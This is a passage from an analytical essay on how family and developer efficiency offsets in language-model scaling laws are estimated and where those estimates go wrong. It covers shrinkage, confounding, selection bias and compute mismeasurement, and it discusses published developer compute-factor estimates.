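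On some benchmarks, a version of Sloth with one intercept for all families had errors similar to those of the full version. Cai and colleagues' later comparison of compute-only lines suggests that family offsets matter least on HellaSwag and Winogrande. Without family intercepts, the average error was only 2.5 points on HellaSwag and 2.7 on Winogrande, and adding them reduced it to 1.8 and 0.9. Both benchmarks load on Sloth's "knowledge" skill, which appears to depend more on size and data, and less on the family, than Sloth's other two skills do.

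The intercepts cut the error much more on other benchmarks, from 19.7 points to 6.4 on IFEval, from 23.7 to 6.2 on BBH, and from 25.6 to 4.3 on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. I would not attribute all of that improvement to differences in recipe.

MuSR scores do not follow model size closely, so errors that large suggest that the single line fit MuSR poorly partly for reasons unrelated to model families.

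### Tests that few models have taken

Sloth can also forecast scores on a benchmark outside the leaderboards. Researchers first fit the skills on leaderboard data, then relate the new benchmark to those skills using the models that have scores on it. They can then estimate the skills of a model that doesn't exist yet and convert them into a score. Maia Polo and colleagues left out both versions of Llama-3 70B and predicted their scores on HumanEval, a programming test, with decent accuracy. They did the same for the instruction-tuned version on a test of emotional intelligence, for which they had scores from only 15 models.

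The fit for AgentBench, a test of multi-step tasks, omitted the family offsets to avoid overfitting. Its forecast for the chat version of Llama-2 70B therefore used only model size and training tokens, as if every family were equally efficient. Leaderboards have scores for hundreds of models on the same benchmarks, but newer and more expensive tests often cover a few dozen at most. Offsets are hardest to estimate without overfitting on those tests, even if families differ more on them.

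### Offsets as draws from a distribution

Sloth's offsets are fixed effects, so the fit estimates each one without assuming how offsets are distributed. Cai and colleagues keep the same skill equation but make the offsets random effects. They treat a family's offsets on the different skills as one draw from a zero-mean normal distribution that all families share. The fit estimates how offsets on different skills correlate and sets the spread on each skill to one to fix the units.

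Because the offsets are correlated across skills, a family's results on one skill help to estimate another. Offsets on the skill tied to BBH correlate at more than 0.5 with those on the skills tied to MATH and HellaSwag. A family that does better than expected on logic puzzles is therefore likely to do better than expected on mathematics too, even if nobody has tested it there.

A random effect also pulls poorly measured offsets toward the average. Actuaries have long used the same idea to decide how much a customer's own claims should count against the average for all customers. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, gives the standard formula for the weight on the customer's own record:

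Z = n / (n + k)

Here n is the amount of data on the customer, and k is the variance within customers divided by the variance between them. For model families, n is the number of models observed, and the estimated offset is Z times the average distance of those models from the shared trend.

Suppose the true offsets have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale, and each model differs from its family's line by about 0.3. Then k = 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Suppose also that one family's observed models average 0.8 above the trend. At Mertens and colleagues' slope of 0.79, a fixed effect of 0.8 corresponds to a compute factor of about 10. The table shows the random-effect estimates, including a case where individual models are twice as noisy.

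| Noise of each model | Models observed | Weight Z | Estimated offset | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 6.1 |

With one noisy model, the apparent tenfold advantage shrinks to less than threefold. Shrinkage is especially useful for comparing many families, because the family with the largest raw offset often has only one model, which scored well by chance. However, shrinkage understates the advantage of an exceptional family until it has released several models.

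The formula is exact for a straight line with normal noise and approximate for the statistical model that Cai and colleagues use. Their model also probably shrinks the offsets less than it should. It has no term for one AI model being unusually good or bad overall, so it treats that AI model's scores on different benchmarks as independent once the family's offsets are known. If 12 benchmarks all measured one skill with a noise of 0.3, a single AI model would count as 12 observations and get a weight of 0.97 instead of 0.74.

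Random effects, unlike fixed effects, require the assumption that the distribution of offsets is the same for families of large models and families of small ones. If developers with better recipes also tend to train larger models, this assumption is false, and the shared slopes have some of the same bias as a single line fitted to all families.

### Naming the skills in advance

Cai and colleagues also change how the model treats scores. They assume that each score follows a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its variance is

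μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ_j)

where μ is the predicted score and φ_j is a precision specific to the benchmark. With φ_j = 100, the standard deviation is about five percentage points for a predicted score of 50% and three points for a predicted score of 90%.

Before fitting, the researchers chose an anchor benchmark for each skill. Each anchor depends only on its own skill, and so defines what that skill means. The anchors are MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BBH for logical and linguistic reasoning. Other reasonable anchors gave similar loadings. A standard criterion for choosing the number of skills slightly favored six, but three of the six were highly correlated, so the researchers used four.

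The likelihood averages over every value that a family's offsets might take, so the fit can't compute it directly. It approximates the average with 10,000 random draws and improves the parameters over 20,000 steps. Cai and colleagues prove that the estimates of the shared quantities, such as slopes and loadings, approach the true values as the number of families grows, even if each family has only a few models. Sloth has no such guarantee because it uses fixed effects, so each new family adds unknowns as well as data.

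The guarantee does not cover the individual offsets, because adding other families to the dataset provides no more models from a family that has only one public model. For such a family, the method gives a range of plausible offsets based on its scores and the distribution of offsets across all families.

The proof also assumes that families are independent, which is doubtful for this dataset. Many of the 170 families are other developers' fine-tuned versions of the same few base models, including dozens derived from Llama 3 or Gemma 2. Families built on the same base model share most of their training, so their offsets are probably similar. The data therefore contain less information than 170 independent families would, and the published standard errors are likely too small.

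### Prediction intervals for a partly observed family

Earlier methods, including Sloth, predict a single score. Cai and colleagues can also give a range that should contain the score 95% of the time. To compute it, they draw a set of shared parameters from their estimated distribution, then a set of offsets that fits the family's observed models, and finally a score from the resulting beta distribution. They repeat this many times and take the middle 95% of the simulated scores as the range.

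They tested this on large models such as Qwen-2-72B and Llama-3-70B, and included smaller models from the same families in the fit. Nearly all the intervals contained the observed score, which is encouraging, though they do not give an exact coverage rate. Very wide intervals would also pass this test, but most were fairly narrow, except on MuSR and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

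The researchers generated artificial data from their own model 200 times and checked how often 95% confidence intervals for the shared slopes contained the true values. The rates ranged from 91% to 100%. This shows that the calculations work when the model is correct, but it doesn't test whether the model is correct for real families.

Most of an interval's width comes from the unpredictability of individual scores and little from uncertainty about the parameters, so more data may not help much. In the shrinkage example, suppose a new model has a predicted score of 50%, with noise of 0.3 for each model and the same spread of offsets as before. With no observed models from its family, the range of one standard error either way is 36–64%. One observed model narrows this to 40–60%, and five narrow it to 42–58%. Even a perfectly known offset would leave 43–57%, so the first model provides more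 than half of the possible improvement.

### Accuracy against simpler models

In Cai and colleagues' comparison, a compute-only line with family intercepts had an average error of 4.8 points, against 7.1 for their own model with four skills. Sloth's average error ranged from 5.9 points with three skills to 11.7 with two, both with learned curves. Most of the error in the worst case came from MATH, where it averaged 38.5 points. The learned curves had to extrapolate on that benchmark, while fixed curves with the same number of skills had an average error of 11.0 points there.

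The four-skill random-effects model had the lowest error of all the models on MATH, at 3.4 points against 8.2 for the simple line, but it did worse than the simple line on MMLU, at 9.5 against 2.6. The simple line predicts better overall, so the reason to prefer the more elaborate models is that they describe skills and uncertainty.

The paper's supplement describes the test models' families as absent from the fit for this comparison, but estimating a family's intercept requires at least one model from that family. The fit presumably still included smaller models from those families, as in the test of prediction intervals.

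### Disagreement about the shared slopes

Because families differ only in their offsets, both methods imply that the best split of a compute budget between model size and training data is the same for every family. The offset adds the same amount to a skill however the budget is split, so it doesn't affect which split is best. The best split does depend on the skill, and here the two methods give nearly opposite results.

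For a budget of about 3 × 10²² operations, Maia Polo and colleagues find that the best model for "knowledge", the skill behind HellaSwag, ARC and Winogrande, has 0.37 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. For about half that budget, Cai and colleagues find that the best model for the HellaSwag skill has 18 billion parameters and is trained on only 0.15 trillion tokens. The two papers also disagree about mathematics. In Sloth, it belongs to the "reasoning" skill, which depends mainly on model size, but in the later model it depends more on data. They agree that the skill behind BBH favors larger models.

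These extreme recommendations partly reflect the limits the researchers put on the search, and the skill definitions differ. Still, the two datasets overlap heavily and the skill equations are the same, so the slopes seem to vary with modeling choices by more than their standard errors would account for.

This affects the offsets, because an offset is what remains after the shared slopes have accounted for size and data. Suppose one fit has a slope on the natural logarithm of tokens that is 0.2 higher than the other's. The offset of a family trained on 15 trillion tokens would then fall by 0.4 relative to that of a family trained on 2 trillion, even though no score changed. Cai and colleagues also suggest letting the slopes vary by family in future work, since base models and their post-trained versions may gain differently from more parameters or data.

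## What data can and cannot identify an offset

Any error in the shared slope carries over into the offsets, so the choice of data for estimating the slope matters. Data identify a quantity if enough observations of the same kind would narrow it down to a single value. Whether public models identify the offsets depends less on how many there are than on how they are divided into families and why developers chose the amounts of compute they did.

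### Where the slope comes from

In the equation with one slope β and an intercept α_f for each family, α_f is the same for every model in a family. Subtracting the family's averages from both sides therefore removes it:

logit(y) − family average = β × (log₁₀ C − family average)

A least-squares fit to these differences gives exactly the same slope as a fit that includes all the intercepts. The slope depends only on how much better larger models do than smaller ones in the same family.

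If each family has its own fixed intercept, a family with only one public model adds nothing to the estimate of the slope, because its intercept can be set to fit that model exactly whatever the slope is. Cai and colleagues' data contain 285 models from 170 families, so at least 55 families have only one model. The intercepts would use 170 of the 285 degrees of freedom and leave 115 for estimating the slope and the noise.

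The spacing between sizes also matters, because the weight two sizes carry grows with the square of the gap between them on a logarithmic compute scale. Two sizes a factor of ten apart carry about 11 times as much weight as two sizes a factor of two apart.

An invented example with two families and no noise shows what the intercepts do. The entries are logits.

| log₁₀ of compute | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
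|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | −1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Family B | | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Within each family, ten times more compute adds 1 to the logit, so the slope is 1. At 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations, where both families have a model, B's logit is 1 higher than A's. B's offset relative to A is therefore +1. A reaches the same logit with 10²⁴ operations as B does with 10²³, so B's compute factor is 10.

A single line fitted to all six points without offsets has a slope of 1.27, steeper than either family's own line. B has the better recipe and also used ten times more compute on average, so the single line's slope includes part of the recipe's effect. A averages a logit of 0 at 10²³ operations and B averages 2 at 10²⁴, so the slope between the family averages is 2. The single line's slope is a weighted average of the slope of 1 within families (73% weight) and the slope of 2 between them (27% weight).

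The bias can go the other way. If B had the same recipe but had trained its models with 10²¹ to 10²³ operations, the single line would have a slope of 0.73. Leaving out the offsets makes the slope too steep when efficient families use more compute, and too shallow when they use less.

A random-effects fit falls in between. With the noise and spread from the earlier shrinkage example (0.3 for each model, 0.5 across families), it would give a slope of about 1.04 for A and B, which is close to the truth only because each family has three models. A family with one model can inform the slope only through comparison with other families. A random-effects fit can use that comparison, but doing so reintroduces the bias that the intercepts were supposed to remove.

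The same thing happens with real models. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how their capability scale rises with compute inside three Llama families, and then across all models with known compute. The slope was 0.39 capability units per tenfold increase in compute inside families and 0.51 across all models, about 30% steeper. They expected the steeper slope across all models because better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together. The choice of slope changes their estimate of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. For models at the frontier of capability, the within-family slope implies a sixfold reduction each year, while the steeper slope implies a 2.7-fold reduction.

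The within-family figure is less biased but noisy. It comes from twelve models, four in each family, and the slope ranges from 0.28 for Llama 3.1 to 0.46 for Llama 2. Changing the slope alone across that range moves the estimated yearly reduction from 20-fold to fourfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but have no explanation for it.

### From an offset to a compute factor

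Suppose a family has an offset a relative to some baseline, and let M be the multiple of compute that would give the baseline the same boost. Then

β × log₁₀ C + a = β × log₁₀(M × C)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a = β × log₁₀ M, and

M = 10^(a/β)

Mertens and colleagues use this formula to turn their developer offsets into compute factors. The formula doesn't depend on C, so the factor is the same for small and large models. This result follows from the assumption of a common slope, so it isn't evidence that real recipes behave this way.

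The choice of baseline also matters, because offsets have no natural zero. In Mertens and colleagues' fit to all 809 models, the baseline is a group of small developers, and DeepSeek's offset is +0.28, a compute factor of 2.3. In their fit to major developers alone, the baseline is Nvidia, and DeepSeek's offset is −1.16, a factor of about one twentieth. The drop comes almost entirely from the change of baseline, since Nvidia's offset in the full fit was 1.41, which is 1.13 above DeepSeek's.

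Compute factors are sensitive to errors in the slope because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. Mertens and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192. At that slope, an offset of 1 corresponds to a compute factor of 18. The factor is 10 if the slope is one standard error higher and 47 if it is one standard error lower. Two standard errors either way give a range from 7 to nearly 300.

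A change in the slope usually changes the offset as well. Writing the offset in terms of the two families' averages gives

log₁₀ M = (gap in average logit) / β − (gap in average log₁₀ compute)

The first term is the extra compute that could have produced the score gap, and the second is the extra compute the family actually used. For A and B, the difference is 2/1 − 1 = 1, which gives the factor of 10. The single line's slope of 1.27 is 27% too steep, so it gives 2/1.27 − 1 = 0.57, which understates the advantage as a factor of 3.7.

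### An old problem in farm economics

Economists ran into this bias decades earlier, when they estimated production functions for farms. Their elasticities give the percentage by which output rises when an input such as land or labor rises by 1%. Marschak and Andrews pointed out in 1944 that firms choose their inputs (recounted in Mundlak's *Production and Supply*, 1998). Good managers get more out of each acre, which makes it worthwhile for them to use more of every input. An economist who has no measure of management then attributes part of its effect to the inputs.

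Economists who studied Iowa farms that same year knew they had left management out. They speculated that including it would raise the sum of the elasticities, though one acknowledged that it might fall. Mundlak's 1961 study gave each Israeli family farm in its sample its own intercept, which plays the same role as a model family's efficiency offset. The sum fell from roughly 1 to roughly 0.8, which means that doubling every input would raise output by only about 74% instead of doubling it. Mundlak interpreted the 0.2 drop as management's share, and later used the method to estimate how managerial capacity varied from farm to farm.

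*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual estimates of algorithmic progress to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that capital and labor do not explain. The offsets are also residuals, so they include whatever the analyst left out or mismeasured as well as algorithmic progress. The paper also argues that one multiplier for all scales is the wrong model, because progress so far has mostly favored large training runs.

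A farm's intercept removes only what stays constant on that farm. The economists Levinsohn and Petrin describe a problem that can remain, because a firm may respond to a burst of productivity by using more inputs. Similarly, a developer whose small models turn out well may then decide to train a large one. If all the models share the same recipe, the family's intercept accounts for the recipe's quality. But if the large model also gets cleaner data or more careful tuning, the estimated slope within the family will be too steep. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) gives some reason to expect this, since it suggests that developers put more effort into optimizing their largest training runs.

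Estimates without family or developer intercepts are more vulnerable to error. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. They modeled efficiency as depending only on the date, which assumes that all labs had equally good algorithms in a given year.

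Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that labs differ and that each lab chooses its compute knowing how good its algorithms are. This biases the estimated rate of progress in a direction that is hard to guess. The estimate is too low if labs with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, and too high if labs with better algorithms scale less because they are already ahead. Whitfill proves that, under mild conditions, the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between dataset size and hidden algorithm quality.

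In simulations with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. These figures depend on how much Whitfill assumed labs to differ. A cruder check compares estimates of the exponent that governs how fast loss falls with more data. The estimate is about 0.37 from controlled experiments and about 0.04 from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which would mean that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues overstated progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this check a first pass, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

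Family intercepts would remove the part of this bias that comes from lasting differences between families. Developer intercepts would remove less, because a developer's algorithms improve between generations while its intercept stays the same.

### Reading the slope as an effect of compute

A forecaster needs only a line that predicts well, but saying that a recipe is worth ten times the compute is a causal claim. It means that the baseline recipe would have reached the same score with ten times the compute. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) set out three assumptions under which an association can be interpreted as a causal effect, and observe that studies of public models have mostly ignored them.

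Exchangeability means that models with a lot of compute do not otherwise differ systematically from models with little. Public models plainly do differ in this way. With family intercepts, the assumption has to hold only among models of the same family. Researchers can't test the assumption with observational data alone, because the data do not include what a model would have scored with a different amount of compute.

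Positivity means that every amount of compute of interest has some chance of appearing in the data. König and colleagues point out that comparing only within groups makes this requirement stricter, since each amount must then have a chance of appearing in each group. A one-model family covers a single amount and most families cover only a few, so the fit relies on the assumption of a straight line for the rest. Families A and B have two amounts in common, so the gap between them is visible there without extrapolation. If all of B's models had used at least 10²⁶ operations, its offset would depend on A's line staying straight for another two orders of magnitude.

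The third assumption, the stable unit treatment value assumption, has two parts. One is that training one model does not change another model's score. Distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger model's outputs, violates this. The small model scores higher than its own compute would explain, so the estimated slope within the family is too shallow and the compute factors are too large. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models for a similar reason. Restoring them added one family, Qwen 2.5, and lowered the average slope only from 0.39 to 0.37, though developers often don't disclose distillation.

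The other part is that a given amount of compute should be the same treatment in every model family. It may not be if developers divide compute differently between model size and training text. Sloth addresses this problem by fitting a separate slope for each.

### Families and release dates coincide

Developers usually release a family's models close together. If they release them all on the same day, the date is constant within the family, and subtracting the family's average removes the effect of the date along with that of the recipe. No amount of such data can separate what is special about a family from what the whole field had learned by then.

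The error makes newer families look better than their developers' own contribution would justify. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' median estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, general progress alone would give an average family an advantage of a factor of about 7 over an average family released two years earlier. This matters when someone uses the offset to claim that one developer is more skilled than another, but not when they use it to predict how the family's next size will perform, since that prediction needs general progress and the developer's contribution combined.

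General progress has more than one source. König and colleagues treat calendar time as a confounder, meaning something that influences both the recipe and the score. Newer models have newer architectures, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble the benchmark tasks. A comparison of old and new families might therefore credit the architecture with gains that came from the data.

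Developer offsets are easier to separate from dates, because one developer releases models over several years. Mertens and colleagues include an effect for each of three release periods, so that they compare developers with others active at the same time. They got similar developer offsets with quarterly effects and with smooth time trends. But the date effect depends on which models are in the sample. Across all 809 models, the last period's models are 7.5 times as compute-efficient as the first period's. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.2, and the underlying coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

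They also assume that each developer's offset stays constant after allowing for the period, but they had too few models to test this.

### Errors in the compute figures

The harm from a wrong compute figure depends on whether the whole family shares the error. Meta trained all three Llama-2 models on 2 trillion tokens, so an analyst who thought the number was 1 trillion would halve all three compute estimates. The slope within the family would not change, but Llama-2 would look twice as efficient as it is.

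Errors in compute estimates flatten the fitted slope when they differ from model to model. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* acknowledges that noise in its compute estimates lowers the estimated effect of compute. Family intercepts make this worse. With many two-model families whose models differ in size by about a factor of three, a true slope of 1 would appear as roughly 0.58 if each compute estimate were independently wrong by a factor of about two. With the same errors, a comparison across families whose compute typically differs from the average by a factor of ten would give a slope of about 0.92.

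So the intercepts protect against one bias but increase exposure to another. When the offset is divided by a slope of 0.58, an offset of 1 becomes a compute factor of about 53 instead of the correct 10.

Recorded compute also usually omits failed runs and the search for good settings. If the omitted proportion is constant within each family, the slope doesn't change, and if it is also the same across families, neither do the offsets. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* leaves open whether larger runs require proportionally more compute for choosing settings. If they do, total compute grows faster than recorded compute, and the fitted slope is too steep.

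The usual compute formula also leaves out most of the compute used to train reasoning models, because it doesn't count reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. Omitting this compute makes a family look more efficient than it is. If only the family's largest model gets this training, the omission also makes the slope within the family too steep.

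Compute spent while answering is harder to handle because it isn't training compute. A reasoning model can score differently depending on how long it is allowed to think, so it can have a different offset at each setting. Adding the two kinds of compute would not help, since there is no reason to expect a unit of each to have the same effect on the score.

When Mertens and colleagues put their ten excluded reasoning models back, the shares of variance stayed the same, but compute explained less of the progress at the frontier. Ten models among 809 could hardly change the overall shares, but excluding them is still serious, because every model that advanced the frontier on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

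### Which models developers publish

Developers choose which of their models to make public. König and colleagues describe the decision to publish as a collider, a variable that depends on two others. Looking only at cases where a collider took a particular value creates an association between those two variables. They cite evidence that some labs privately tested many variants of a model before publishing the best score. A high published score is then more likely to come from a lab that had the resources for many attempts, even if its recipe is no better.

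Suppose a lab trains ten variants that differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the logit scale, and publishes the best one. On average, that variant will be 0.46 above the mean, which at Mertens and colleagues' slope is equivalent to almost 4 times as much compute. This advantage isn't real if it comes from luck in the test, but if the variant really is better, its compute should include the other nine training runs.

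Selection can also bias the slope. If developers withhold any model that scores below some threshold, small models appear only when they did unusually well for their size, while large models clear the threshold anyway. The fitted slope is then too shallow, which makes the compute factors too large. If every lab selected equally at every size, selection would raise all scores by the same amount, which would change the baseline but not the slope.

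Researchers introduce a second round of selection when they drop models with unknown compute. According to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, compute figures are probably more common for compute-intensive or record-setting work, though it is unclear how much bias this causes.

### Offsets on skills and offsets on tests

Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can mix latent skills in different ways without changing any prediction. However, mixing the skills differently changes a family's offsets on them.

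Suppose a family is ahead by 1 on skill one and by 0 on skill two, and a benchmark's logit is 2 × skill one + 1 × skill two. The family is then ahead by 2 on the benchmark. If we replace the two skills with their sum and their difference, the family is ahead by 1 on both new skills and the benchmark's weights become 1.5 and 0.5, so the family's lead on the benchmark is still 2.

The compute factor calculated from that lead also stays the same, so offsets on particular tests are safer to report than offsets on skills. Collecting more models would not remove the ambiguity, because all such mixtures fit any dataset equally well.

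### Which problems more models would solve

More sizes within families help most. They reduce the noise in the slope and in each family's offset. If they widen the range of compute, they also reduce how much errors in the compute estimates flatten the slope. With a noise of 0.3 for each model, the compute factor for a one-model family has a standard error of a factor of 2.4 in either direction, before counting uncertainty about the slope. With three models, that falls to a factor of about 1.7.

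Adding families is a poor substitute for adding models to existing ones. New families with at least two models improve the estimate of the slope, but they do little to identify the offset of any family already in the data. Schmidt and Sickles (1984), in *Production Frontiers and Panel Data*, explain the equivalent problem for firms. An economist with a single observation of a firm can estimate its distance from the trend, but that distance mixes inefficiency with luck, and adding more firms does not remove the uncertainty about how much is inefficiency. Only repeated observations of the same firm can separate the two.

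Pooling more families can make the slope less useful for the family being studied. König and colleagues note that if compute has different effects in different families, the pooled slope is an average that may be wrong for every one of them. Checking this requires fitting a separate slope for each family, which takes more models from each.

For most of the other problems, adding more public models would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Each new family would still have one release date. Developers would still choose how much compute to use and which models to publish, and many would still keep their token counts secret. Disclosing token counts would solve that last problem, and one developer's accurate training log would help more with it than another hundred leaderboard entries.

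Whitfill suggests two ways to deal with the choice of compute. One is to find an instrument, something that changes how much compute a lab uses without changing the quality of its algorithms. Farm economists have used input prices as instruments, although Mundlak notes that competitive firms should all face the same prices, which leaves little variation to use. A sudden chip shortage at one lab might work if the lab did not respond by improving its algorithms, but that seems a strong assumption.

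A lab could also identify the offset by experiment. It would train recipes A and B at the same three amounts of compute, with known data and no selection of the results, and read the offset directly from the gap between them. Few labs can afford to do this with large models. An experiment on small models would measure the offset correctly at their scale, but it would still be an assumption that the offset stays the same at a thousand times the compute.

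## How large the offsets are and whether they hold across scales

The most detailed published estimates of efficiency offsets come from Mertens and colleagues, who asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" or simply use more compute. They fitted one equation to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

logit(y) = constant + β × log₁₀ C + period effect + developer offset + residual

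The score y is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Ten major developers each have their own offset. The other developers form three groups by their models' average compute, and the group with the lowest average is the baseline. The residual is how far a model scores above or below the score predicted from its compute, release period and developer.

### Shares of the variation

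Compute, release period and developer together account for 53% of the variation in the logits. These factors overlap because some developers train larger models and larger models tend to be newer, so a regression attributes the shared variation to whichever factor enters first. To divide the 53% among them, Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of entry. Compute accounts for 32% of the variation, the developer for 14% and the release period for about 7%. The remaining 47% is differences between models that none of the three explains.

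These shares depend on the sample. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rises to 45%. When Mertens and colleagues split those models in half by compute, each half covers a narrower range, so differences in compute explain less. The developer's share reaches 34% in one of their samples.

Compute is the largest contributor to progress at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Llama-2 70B, with a corrected score of 30%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, with 85%, a gain of 2.5 on the logit scale. In the fitted equation, compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, contributes +2.9, shared progress +0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's offset and Meta's +0.3. The change in the residual contributes −1.3, because Llama-2 70B scored about 0.9 above its predicted value and GPT-4.5 about 0.5 below.

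Efficiency matters more for small models. Google's Flan-UL2 scored 17% in early 2023, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18% with a fiftieth of the compute. In the equation, the change of developer adds 0.8 and shared progress adds 0.7, which together make up for the 1.4 lost by using less compute.

All the estimated shared progress, a compute factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last, came between the first two periods. The period effect is 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 for the next nine months. Converting the 7.5 to a yearly rate and extending it would therefore assume a steady trend that the estimates don't show.

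### From 2.3 times to 60 times

Dividing each developer's offset by the slope of 0.789 gives the power of ten in its compute factor.

| Developer | Offset | Published standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.63 | 0.20 | 6.2 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.67 | 0.20 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 0.66 | 8.7 |
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.69 | 10.5 |
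| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13.4 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 22.8 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61.6 |

Every major developer does better than the baseline of small developers, so the factor of about 60 is a comparison with that baseline. The gap between Microsoft and DeepSeek is a factor of about 27.

Two models from the same developer often differ by more than two typical developers do. Mertens and colleagues measured each major developer's models against that developer's average and found that the 90th percentile of these residuals is 41 times as compute-efficient as the 10th. If the residuals are roughly normal, their standard deviation is about 0.5 on the logit scale, or a compute factor of 4.3. The ten developer offsets in the table have a standard deviation of 0.36, or a factor of 2.9. Knowing who made a model still helps to predict its score.

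The gaps also depend on the test. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard math problems, shared progress is 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and the spread between models is 186-fold instead of 41-fold.

### How uncertain the factors are

Microsoft's factor is less precise than its published standard error of 0.09 makes it look, because the factor also depends on the slope. With the offset held fixed, the factor is about 227 if the slope is one standard error (0.192) lower and about 27 if it is one standard error higher.

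The offset's standard error is also misleading. Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by developer, which allows for all of one developer's models being better or worse than expected for a common reason. The calculation adds up the errors of each developer's models to measure how far they move together. This is sensible for the slope, which depends on many developers. But the regression sets each major developer's offset so that its models' errors sum to zero. The calculation therefore can't detect a common error in Microsoft's models, because the offset has already absorbed it.

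The remaining uncertainty in the published figure comes from the other coefficients, mainly the slope. This probably explains why OpenAI's standard error is ten times Nvidia's. OpenAI's models use far more compute than the baseline group's, so a small change in the slope changes their predicted scores a lot, and the offset has to compensate. The data hardly constrain OpenAI's compute factor. If all of OpenAI's standard error comes from uncertainty in the slope, the factor would be about 1.3 with the slope one standard error higher and over 300 with the slope one standard error lower.

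The residuals give a better idea of the missing uncertainty. The ten major developers have about 12 models each. If a developer's 12 models were independent, a residual standard deviation of 0.5 would give its offset a standard error of 0.14, or a factor of 1.5 either way. If all 12 were versions of one base model, the standard error could be close to 0.5.

Mertens and colleagues found token counts for 211 base models and gave most fine-tuned models the count of their base. These bases underlie 770 of the leaderboard models, an average of between three and four each, so the 809 models represent far fewer than 809 independent training runs. Many of the 687 models from other developers are presumably fine-tuned versions of a major developer's model, which would mean the baseline mixes small and large developers' recipes.

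Any error in the outside guesses of closed models' compute also affects their factors. The sample has no reasoning models and ends in March 2025, so all the factors describe a kind of model that was already losing its place at the frontier.

### Smaller and larger models from the same developers

An offset that holds across scales would be the same for a developer's small models and its large ones. Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation separately to the smaller and larger halves of the 122 models from major developers, which allows a rough test of this.

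The slope is much steeper in the smaller half, where ten times more compute adds 1.096 to the logit (standard error 0.240), than in the larger half, where it adds 0.467 (standard error 0.116). The first gain would raise a score of 50% to 75%, and the second would raise it to 61%. An offset of 1 is equivalent to 8 times as much compute at the steeper slope and almost 140 times as much at the shallower one. Even if every offset were constant on the logit scale, the equivalent compute factor would therefore differ between the two halves.

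The published developer coefficients aren't directly comparable between the two halves, because they measure distance from Nvidia, whose smaller models may differ in relative efficiency from its larger ones. The gap between two other developers doesn't depend on this baseline. The table therefore gives compute factors relative to Meta, which has models in both halves, using the slope from each fit.

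| Developer | All sizes | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 17 | 37 | 9.5 |
| 01.AI | 8.8 | 21 | 4.2 |
| Google | 2.3 | 2.0 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 0.96 | 1.8 | 7.4 |

The table omits Qwen, whose published coefficient for the smaller half is positive while every other developer's is negative, possibly because of a misprint.

Microsoft's compute advantage over Meta falls from a factor of 37 in the smaller half to 9.5 in the larger half. It also shrinks on the logit scale, from 1.72 to 0.46, so the gap between their scores does narrow. 01.AI's lead shrinks in the same way. Google's lead hardly changes on the logit scale (0.34 and 0.42), and its compute factor quadruples only because the slope is much shallower in the larger half.

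DeepSeek is an example of how a common slope can distort the offsets when the true trend bends. It is ahead of Meta in both halves but level with it in the fit to all sizes. This can happen if the common slope is too steep for large models and DeepSeek has proportionally more of them, because the equation then overpredicts DeepSeek's performance.

Nvidia's offset changes the most between the smaller and larger models. Among the smaller models, Nvidia is 2.6 times as efficient as Microsoft. Among the larger ones, it trails Microsoft by 2.5 on the logit scale, which at the shallower slope is a factor of about 200,000 in efficiency. Differences in training methods are unlikely to produce a gap that large. A few unusually low scores are a better explanation, and they would also explain why every other developer in the larger half appears so far ahead of Nvidia.

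With 61 models in each half, the other gaps are imprecise too. If each developer had six models in each half and the models varied independently by 0.5, the fall in Microsoft's lead would be about three times its standard error, and the changes for Google and DeepSeek would be well within the noise. The true counts differ and the models are not independent, so I consider the fall in Microsoft's lead suggestive and the order of the developers in the middle unknown.

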